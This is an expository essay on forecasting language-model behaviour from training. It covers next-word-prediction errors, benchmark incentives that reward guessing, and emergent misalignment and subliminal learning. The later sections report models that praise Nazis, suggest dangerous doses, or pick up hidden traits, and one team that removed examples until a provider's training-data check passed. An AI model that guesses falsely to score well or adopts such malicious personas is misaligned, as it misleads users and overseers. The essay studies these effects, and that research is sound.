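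The error comes from treating the result selection favored as the goal people acquired. For most of human history, sex led to children, so a desire for sex and a desire for children had similar effects on the number of descendants. Contraception separated sex from having children, as the last question in the Deep Value Benchmark separates a value from a surface feature. An observer who also knew that the brain's reward system responds to sex itself could have predicted the demand for contraception. The same ambiguity arises when the behavioral selection model is used to predict an AI system's motivations from its training.

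Some researchers hope to use evolution to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A craving for cake, for example, might count as rational in our ancestors' environment, where sugar was scarce. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for, which they consider certainly false.

Writers on AI also use evolution as an analogy. They argue that natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce but produced beings with other goals, so training an AI system to pursue one goal may also produce a system that pursues a different one. Turner and Pope reject the comparison. Selection changes genes, which build a reward system and a brain that can learn, and a person's values form only after that. AI training directly adjusts the network that will act. They therefore think training resembles a person's learning during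 life much more than it resembles evolution.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related argument about abilities. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which AI systems suddenly improve much faster than their training can account for, as humans did when civilization outpaced biological evolution. Pope argues that humans progressed suddenly because they began to pass on their knowledge, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. AI training already keeps what a network has learned from one step to the next, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump.

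Critics replied that other animals also pass on learned behavior, and that explaining one case does not make it irrelevant to all others. Pope's argument weakens specific forecasts that depend on the jump in human abilities. It is less effective against the more general warning that a process can select for one thing and produce a desire for another, since contraception is a real example of this. But a single example cannot show how often this happens or what the other desire will be.

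### What a process model would have to get right

To predict an individual's values, a process model would need the strength of that person's innate rewards, their relevant experiences, and a rule for what people learn from those experiences. The rule may be the hardest to get. A child whose teacher praises her for telling the truth might learn to value honesty, praise or pleasing teachers. She will behave the same way at school in all three cases unless a lie would please the teacher. The model would also have to separate lasting values from reactions to current events, as the dispute over inflation shows.

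Researchers have made more progress with a narrower task, modeling how adults reach moral judgments. In 2020 Sydney Levine and colleagues studied judgments about a new fishing hook that would do no harm if one person used it but would destroy the fish stock if many did. Their model assumes that people ask what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to do so. As the model predicts, people were less willing to accept one person's use of the hook when many others also wanted to use it. A model that counts only the harm one person does would predict no difference.

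In 2025 Levine and another group of researchers proposed that AI systems should use a broader version of this idea, called resource-rational contractualism. The system tries to estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to, and saves effort by using rules and other shortcuts where these usually lead to the same result. Such a system could handle a situation that no existing rule covers, but to estimate what people would agree to, it needs information about what each person wants, which still has to come from asking or observing them.

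Asking people is also unreliable, because even the order of the questions can change how they describe their values. A process model could replace asking only if it predicted people's later choices better than their own answers did, especially after their circumstances had changed. Inglehart's model passed a loose version of this test for whole generations, over a longer period than any survey in 1970 could cover. Nobody has a process model that predicts one person's choices next week as well as a few questions do.

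An accurate process model might show that the sight of food triggers one learned desire and that planning a diet activates another. A helper would still need to know which desire the woman wants to act on before deciding whether to offer her a slice of the cake or put it away, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

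## Predicting a language model's errors from what it was trained to do

The experiences that shape a person's values mostly go unrecorded, but developers choose how to train a language model. Outsiders know the general outline of that training even when the details are secret, so they can try to predict the model's behavior from that outline.

In pretraining, a language model mostly learns to predict the next word. The model receives the start of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "She poured the tea into the", it might give "cup" 40%, "pot" 10% and "treaty" almost nothing. If the text continues with "pot", training adjusts the weights slightly so that "pot" becomes more likely in similar places. Training repeats this step over a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. To answer a question, the finished model continues the text of the question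 one word at a time.

### Predicting errors before testing

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what would be easy or hard for a system trained to predict the next word. Biologists reason the same way when they predict the sex ratio of a wasp's offspring from natural selection. The method uses only the general nature of pretraining and does not require a model's weights, its past answers, or the contents of a particular fine-tuning dataset.

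The researchers made three predictions about tasks that a simple procedure can solve, where probability should not matter:

1. Models will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, because the training text contains fewer examples of them.
2. They will make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text.
3. Unlikely inputs will sometimes cause mistakes too, but will matter less than unlikely answers.

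The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an answer satisfies

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how well the answer fits the input, and the second is how common the answer is as a piece of text. One example is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

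Suppose a coded sentence decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Someone who knows the cipher perfectly can rule out "own", however odd "owl" seems. A model that knows it imperfectly might judge that the coded letters fit "owl" 20 times better than "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more common than "owl" in such a sentence, the model will favor "own" by 50 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

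### Likely and unlikely answers, common and rare tasks

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, on 11 tasks. For likely answers they took 100 sentences from a news site. They then replaced some words with improbable ones, and shuffled the result to produce unlikely answers. The acronym task used common and rare words instead. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
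|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form a word from the first letters of other words | 76% | 67% |

To test the first prediction, they compared common tasks with rare variants:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare variant | Accuracy |
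|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 applied it more accurately when the question mentioned temperature. Complexity cannot explain the result for ciphers, because GPT-4 decoded a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, 76% of the time. Sorting provides a control. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order were about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

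The reasoning also predicted which wrong answers would appear. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one, both models gave the ordinary word more often than they correctly decoded the implausible one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility".

Contrary to expectation, GPT-4 was better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at rot-13, by far the most common shift in the web sample. This may be because its training text differed from the sample. Unlikely inputs had a clear effect on GPT-4 in only one of four tasks, and in one counting test they slightly helped. The third prediction was only that inputs would sometimes matter, so these results hardly count against it. Inputs mattered a great deal for birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most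 frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

The predictions were only about the direction of each effect, so no one could have used the argument to work out that accuracy on unlikely rot-13 sentences would be 13% rather than 40%.

### What changed with reasoning models

*Embers of Autoregression* considered only next-word prediction and left later training for future work. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier paper's tests on an early version of o1.

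o1 did much better, but the accuracy of its cipher decoding still ranged from 92% for the likeliest answers to 47% for the least likely. That gap of 45 percentage points is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. On the original rare tasks, the difference almost vanished. o1 formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time.

Since scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, the researchers made two tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 once the answers were less likely. The researchers also measured how much o1 wrote before answering. It wrote far more on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even where its accuracy was the same, but the amount was almost the same within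 each of the other three pairs of tasks.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that a prediction must account for every kind of training a model has had. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems should make a model better at tasks like these, while pretraining should leave it sensitive to probability, and o1 showed both effects.

o1 is now two years old, and its scores are a poor guide to how often the models of 2026 fail at such tasks. The argument predicts where any remaining errors should be concentrated, so it becomes harder to test as errors become rarer.

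*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested a more basic form of the idea on more than 1,400 pretraining snapshots of much smaller models. Three quantities together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. The pattern was much the same for three network designs, which suggests that the training task matters more here than the design. But the study covers only pretrained models and ordinary sentences, and the remaining few percent could include much of what makes a large model useful.

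### Why models guess

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace such errors to both pretraining and the way developers grade models afterward.

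The argument about pretraining extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model has learned that a date comes next, so it supplies one, which will almost always be wrong. A pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of the birthday questions, even if its training text contained no errors.

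A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the problem, but it would be bad at predicting text. Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" only when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because developers want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

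Take a question on which a model's best guess is right one time in four. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so the guess has an expected score of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

while "I don't know" earns 0. Over 100 such questions, guessing adds 25 points and produces 75 false statements. If reinforcement learning uses the same score, it makes guessing more likely, whether or not the model has anything like a desire for reward.

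Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For the guess that is right one time in four:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing | Score of "I don't know" |
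|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.5 | 0 |

A small penalty is not enough to discourage this guess. The threshold has to be above 25%.

The calculation shows which behavior scores best, but not how strongly a given model's training pushed it toward that behavior. Developers also use training methods that reduce hallucinations, and these may partly offset the incentive.

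### Guessing rates in 2026

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 10 has a rate of 50%. Guesses that happen to be right count as correct answers, so the rate leaves them out.

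The November figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October ones from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort, their top setting, and the others at maximum effort:

| Model | Developer | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
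| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

If training rewarded only plain accuracy and worked perfectly, every model would answer every question and every rate would be 100%. The incentive account therefore predicts that models will guess too much and keep doing so as they become more capable. It fits the three highest rates reasonably well. But an incentive that all developers share cannot explain why one model guesses on 4% of the questions it fails and another on 59%.

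That gap must come from something that differs between developers. One may penalize wrong answers more heavily during reinforcement learning, which amounts to setting a higher threshold t. Another may fine-tune its models on more examples of declining to answer. Models may also differ in how well they can tell whether they know something. A model that is 90% confident in its wrong answers will give them even under a threshold of 75%. The rates do not show which of these differences is responsible.

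The rate can also change quickly between one developer's models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accuracy had not fallen. A model could also lower its rate by declining questions that it would have answered correctly, but that would reduce its accuracy.

The incentive is no longer the same everywhere. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the firm's main index. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fewer hallucinations helped raise that model's index score, so developers who want to rank high on the index now have a reason to discourage their models from guessing.

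An obvious way to forecast a rate from past outputs is to assume that a developer's next model will have the same rate as its last. This would have been off by 8 percentage points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, by 7 from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, and by 41 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The incentive account gives no figure for any of these cases. To do better, a forecaster would need to know how each developer had changed its training.

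### What ordinary testing would have shown

Testers usually measure how well a model decodes rot-13 by encoding many ordinary sentences and counting how many it gets right. GPT-4 would have scored about 51% on such a test and o1 about 92%. A tester could reasonably have concluded that o1 had nearly mastered the cipher, without noticing that its accuracy fell to 47% on unlikely sentences. Testing more held-out sentences from the same news site would not have revealed this drop, because they would have been ordinary too.

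Testing more tasks would not necessarily have revealed the pattern either. A tester who saw GPT-4 decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have wrongly expected it to decode a shift of 2. For counting, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how common the correct number was than on how large it was, so it could count 30 letters correctly and fail at 29. A tester would naturally have guessed that longer lists are harder to count.

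Asking GPT-4 how difficult questions were could not replace testing it on them. The researchers asked it to rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, how difficult 15 questions it had answered wrongly had been. It rated all 15 as 1, the easiest.

The analysis of training was needed to suggest varying the probability of the answer. Ordinary testing can then measure the effect, and an output model fitted to the results can predict accuracy on similar questions.

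An accuracy benchmark can favor a model that hallucinates more. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses, is right one time in four, and scores 70% while making 30 false statements. The benchmark ranks the second model higher and does not show that the first is more honest about what it knows. If the benchmark subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the first model would still have 60 points, and the second would have 40.

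## Forecasting misbehavior from training data

The general nature of pretraining was enough to predict where GPT-4 would make mistakes. Developers who fine-tune a model have more information, because they can read the exact training examples in advance. From these they can try to predict what the model will learn, including things they didn't intend to teach.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed how hard it can be to forecast misbehavior from training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw. The users in the examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterward the model also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, and according to Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who complained of boredom. Researchers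 use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, describes two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. When the team removed the security flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the flaws stayed but the users asked for them, for example to study them in a computer security class. Training on flawed code caused misalignment mainly when the examples showed users being deceived about the code they had asked for.

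The misbehavior is intermittent. When one of the team's questions asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, only about 5% of the answers were misaligned. Other training data have stronger effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow datasets about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts.

### Did anyone foresee it?

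Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones hidden among them, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. Asking them beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterward, when a known result tends to look obvious. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect.

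The team that discovered emergent misalignment did not predict it either. *Finding emergent misalignment*, an account by one of its members, says the team wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it did so. OpenAI's automatic check rejected their training file, so they removed the most suspicious examples until it passed. While trying out the trained model, one of them happened to ask how aligned it was with human values, and the answer was surprisingly low. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so they might have missed it if a slightly stricter check had made them remove more.

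Researchers now have a partial explanation. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training teaches it to write as one of them, a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code may change which character it imitates. A helpful character would almost never write such code unasked, so the examples are strong evidence against it. A broadly malicious character and one who is malicious only when writing code would both write it, so the examples don't change their relative probability. If the broadly malicious kind were 1,000 times as common in the pretraining text, to use an invented figure, it would remain 1,000 times as probable. When the user requests the insecure code for a security class, a helpful character would write it too, so the model doesn't need to imitate a different character.

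This reasoning fits the controls and suggests which other data should be dangerous. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that bad advice in many fields causes emergent misalignment, while good advice in the same fields does not. Even wrong answers to math questions can cause it, as can cheating on coding tasks during reinforcement learning.

But the calculation predicts that the model would be malicious nearly all the time, and real models mostly stay helpful. It also doesn't predict which models are susceptible. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, insecure code causes the effect only in versions specialized for coding. Evans suspects that weaker models don't understand what makes the code a betrayal of the user, but he says nobody can fully explain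 the variation.

### Data that look harmless

A programmer could at least see the flaw in Betley's data. In a later experiment, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 answers about topics such as favorite music and philosophers. Each answer was true of many people, but together they fitted only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had left out of the examples. A filter that checks one example at a time would pass all 90, although a person who read them together might guess whom they described.

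Sometimes even reading all the training data doesn't help predict how a model will behave. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% after training on numbers from a teacher with no favorite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher became misaligned too. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

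The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student derive from the same model. Numbers that change a copy of GPT-4.1 have little or no effect on Meta's Llama. A forecast based on the numbers alone would be the same for both students, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Someone who knows which model wrote the numbers can tell the two cases apart, even if they can't interpret the numbers.

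A simplified calculation shows why the match matters. Take a teacher that has acquired its love of owls through fine-tuning, as in some of the experiments. Let the list *a* say how much each weight affects the model's tendency to write a certain number, and let *b* say how much each affects its tendency to name owls. The teacher's fine-tuning adds ε*b* to the weights, where ε is small. This also changes its tendency to write the number, by ε(*a* · *b*), where *a* · *b* measures how far the two lists overlap. Training the student to copy that change moves its weights by ηε(*a* · *b*)*a*, where η sets the size of a training step. The student's tendency to name owls therefore changes by

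ηε(*a* · *b*)²

A square is never negative. Whether the love of owls made the number more common or less common, copying the teacher pushes the student toward owls, and over thousands of numbers the small pushes add up. A student built from a different model has its own lists, *a*′ and *b*′, and the change is

ηε(*a* · *b*)(*a*′ · *b*′)

If the overlaps in the two models are unrelated, this is as likely to be negative as positive, and the pushes roughly cancel.

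On this account, the overlaps can be meaningless accidents of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights of two small models before using each as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried a meaningful association, such as nines for cats because of their nine lives, noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in the other. They conclude that accidental connections play a key role, though perhaps not the only one.

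Knowing the source of the training data also has limits as a predictor. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary text, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models of different designs. Evans mentions that a habit of denying that the year is 2026 passed from one Gemini model to a separately trained one, even though researchers had filtered out examples of it. He suspects that subtle associations in the text got past the filter.

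### A test with 5,000 questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) systematically tests such predictions. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, a type of misbehavior such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that misbehavior. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Separate questions for each failure mode are useful because two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in entirely different ways (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

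Ten of the datasets each contain flawed answers in one field. In one of them, for example, an assistant for journalists claims to have done research it never did. Six contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary training conversations, and in most of these, flawed examples make up 10, 25 or 50% of the data.

To find the correct forecasts, the researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning on 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each question 20 times. Each question has four options, one of which is misaligned. In one question about sycophancy, a user wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is to congratulate him on his instinct.

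A failure mode counts as having "emerged" only if the rise in misaligned answers is statistically significant and exceeds a threshold based on how harmless fine-tuning changes the same model's rate of misaligned answers. The threshold is the average change across the six factual datasets plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the average change were 0.5 percentage points, the standard deviation 0.4 and the multiple 3, the threshold would be 1.7 points. A statistically significant rise from 3% to 5% would then count, but one from 3% to 4.5% would not.

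The split between training and test questions imitates the situation of a developer with a new model and new data. Forecasters could learn from results on the 12 weaker models and 20 of the datasets. The 426 test questions combine the five strongest models with nine other datasets, so a forecaster has to extrapolate to stronger models and new datasets at once. The failure mode emerged in 95 of these cases, or 22%. Even the strongest test models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, are well behind today's leading models.

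### The four signals

Chen and colleagues' own forecaster uses four numbers, all available before the fine-tuning it has to predict:

1. The base rate is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
2. Coherence measures how consistently the dataset pushes toward that failure mode. GPT-5 samples 100–200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second language model reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers average over five readings.
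3. Breadth is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any of the 16 failure modes. It allows for emergent misalignment, in which data that teach one kind of misbehavior also produce others.
4. The prior rate is how often the model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, a standard method for turning several numbers into a probability, combines them. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

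log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior rate

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). For a model with an average prior rate, this gives:

| Case | Base rate | Coherence | Breadth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Common failure, bad dataset | +1 | +1 | +1 | 71% |
| Rare failure, bad dataset | −1 | +1 | +1 | 26% |
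| Common failure, clean dataset | +1 | −1 | −1 | 5% |

Coherence has a minus sign because it is almost the same number as breadth in most cases, so the formula can trade one off against the other. The sign is not evidence that data aimed at a failure mode make that failure less likely. When Chen and colleagues dropped coherence, the forecasts were just as good.

### How the forecasters compared

The main score is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure mode emerged got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Suppose two failures emerged, with forecasts of 60% and 30%, and three did not, with forecasts of 40%, 20% and 10%. Of the six pairs, only 30% against 40% is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.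 Halving every forecast would leave the score unchanged, because only the order matters.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals and logistic regression | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Frontier models, given results of weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Best frontier model prompted directly (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
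| Worst frontier model prompted directly | 0.48 |
| Each model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

All 17 frontier models that read 100 examples and gave a probability did worse than the base rate, which doesn't use the dataset. Models forecasting their own behavior did worse than guessing, but they were also weaker than the other models, so this may reflect a general lack of forecasting ability more than a lack of self-knowledge.

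Results from weaker models trained on the same data raised three frontier models' scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Those training runs cost money, though, and the four-signal forecaster did better without any results on the test datasets.

It did rely on results from other datasets, 2,336 of them. The contribution of each kind of information becomes clearer when the comparison covers only questions about the same failure mode. The figures differ slightly from those above because Chen and colleagues fitted these versions to a little less data:

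| Information used | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior rate | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four signals | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| All except the base rate | 0.655 | – |

The base rate doesn't help a developer choose between two datasets, because it is the same for both. Telling them apart requires reading the data. But without the base rate, the forecaster performs only as well as the best directly prompted model, because it no longer has information about which failures are common.

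The winning formula is therefore closer to an output model than its subject suggests. It uses information about the training process, but nothing in it represents how fine-tuning changes a network, and its weights of 0.96 and 2.40 come from past outcomes. It also uses little information about the particular model, because for a given dataset only the prior rate differs between models, and that rate has a small weight.

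Besides its AUROC of 0.801, the forecaster had an average squared error of 0.134, measured between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not). Always forecasting 22% would have given an error of 0.173, so the forecaster reduced that error by 23%. By the same measure, the best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge reduced the error in predicting children's grades by about 20%. The test includes only nine datasets. When the researchers divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC mostly stayed between 0.71 and 0.90.

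The multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for behavior in real conversations. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 suspicious examples from a set of 1,000 ordinary ones. Removing them lowered the rate of misaligned answers on all four models they tried, although for GPT-4.1 removing 244 examples at random lowered it more. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data had no clear advantage over the unfiltered data.

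Finally, the forecaster had seen outcomes for every failure mode in the test. Before Betley's experiment, nobody had past cases from which to compute a base rate for emergent misalignment, so the benchmark does not show that the method would have predicted it.

### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, gave the name Data2Behavior to the task of predicting unintended behavior before training. Their method for it, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), needs no past outcomes. It uses the model's present mechanism to imitate what training would do:

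1. Run the training examples through the model without changing it, and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each example.
2. Average them over the dataset.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is, while adding a multiple of this average to its activations.
4. Count how often it gives the answer of interest.

The researchers tried this on four datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the subject. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of them. The table gives the share of answers, in percent, that named the favored animal, leader or place, for the open model Qwen3-14B:

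| Subject | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but is far off in size, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. The average error is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for predicting no change.

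Even this small advantage may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for adding the average and report the best result. For Reagan, with an average taken from four examples, a strength of 1 gave 15.6%, 2 gave 17.6%, and 3 gave 0% because the model began to produce nonsense. A forecaster who did not know the outcome could not tell which of these figures to believe.

In the New York case, fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the model almost stop naming New York, with a rate of 0.8% afterward. Compared with that, the New York dataset did slightly raise the preference, to 3.4%. The averaged activations may capture the effect of a dataset's content but miss what any fine-tuning would do to the model. Chen and colleagues' threshold for harmless drift addresses this problem.

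MDF is faster than fine-tuning, taking about 450 seconds on one processor compared with 1,700 to 2,500. But its user has to know what to ask, and someone who saw a list of unrelated sentences would not think to ask about Ronald Reagan.

### Predicting changes in a model's values

Researchers who ask about many traits at once don't have to guess the right one. In 2026 another group tried this with 265 values, from intellectual property rights to luxury. They studied Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers have published its training data and the versions from each stage of training.

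To measure values, the researchers gave each version of Olmo 43,960 requests in which two values conflict. They used another language model to judge which value each answer favored, then ranked the values from the results, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Most of the changes happened in two stages. Fine-tuning on example conversations made Olmo more cautious. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then made it less cautious again, although its developers had selected those pairs carefully. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

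The prediction method resembles Wang and colleagues'. For each training example, the researchers computed the difference between the answer that training favors and an alternative, either the model's own natural answer or the worse answer of the pair. They averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how closely the average pointed in the direction of each value. The values it matched most closely should rise the most. They tried representing the answers with the model's activations, with the gradients that training would use to adjust the model, and with a separate program that represents the meaning of texts.

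The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. It was positive for most methods and models. Activations gave the most consistent results. They also gave a moderate correlation for a dataset of buggy code, where the text-based method failed because it detected only ordinary programming questions.

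However, a forecaster may need very little insight to get a positive correlation. Refusing a request counts in favor of many cautious values at once, so these values rise and fall together. Suppose three of six values rise when a model refuses more and the other three fall. A forecaster who knows only that refusals will increase, and ranks the values within each group as tied, gets a rank correlation of 0.88. The actual predictions sometimes, but not always, did better than this kind of explanation. The researchers then wrote new requests that models rarely refuse, but the cautious values still tended to move together.

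The method made a wrong prediction for a dataset meant to make models harmless. The better answer in each pair was safer than the worse one, so the method predicted that Olmo would become more cautious. Olmo became less cautious, because even the better answers were less safe than what it would have written by itself. The effect of a training example therefore depends on how the model already behaves.

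The researchers called their results "somewhat inconclusive". Their method also predicts only the order of the changes, not how badly a model will behave.

### Does an auditor need the training data?

Even when developers can test a finished model, its training data can help them decide what to ask it. Evans describes a dataset of recipes that were normal except that every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous. The model fine-tuned on them suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A tester who has seen the recipes knows to ask about the sea, which other testers could fail to mention in hundreds of questions.

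Repairing a model can also leave misbehavior that ordinary tests are unlikely to find. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Evans and colleagues found that repairs like this can leave the model misbehaving on prompts that resemble the data that caused the problem.

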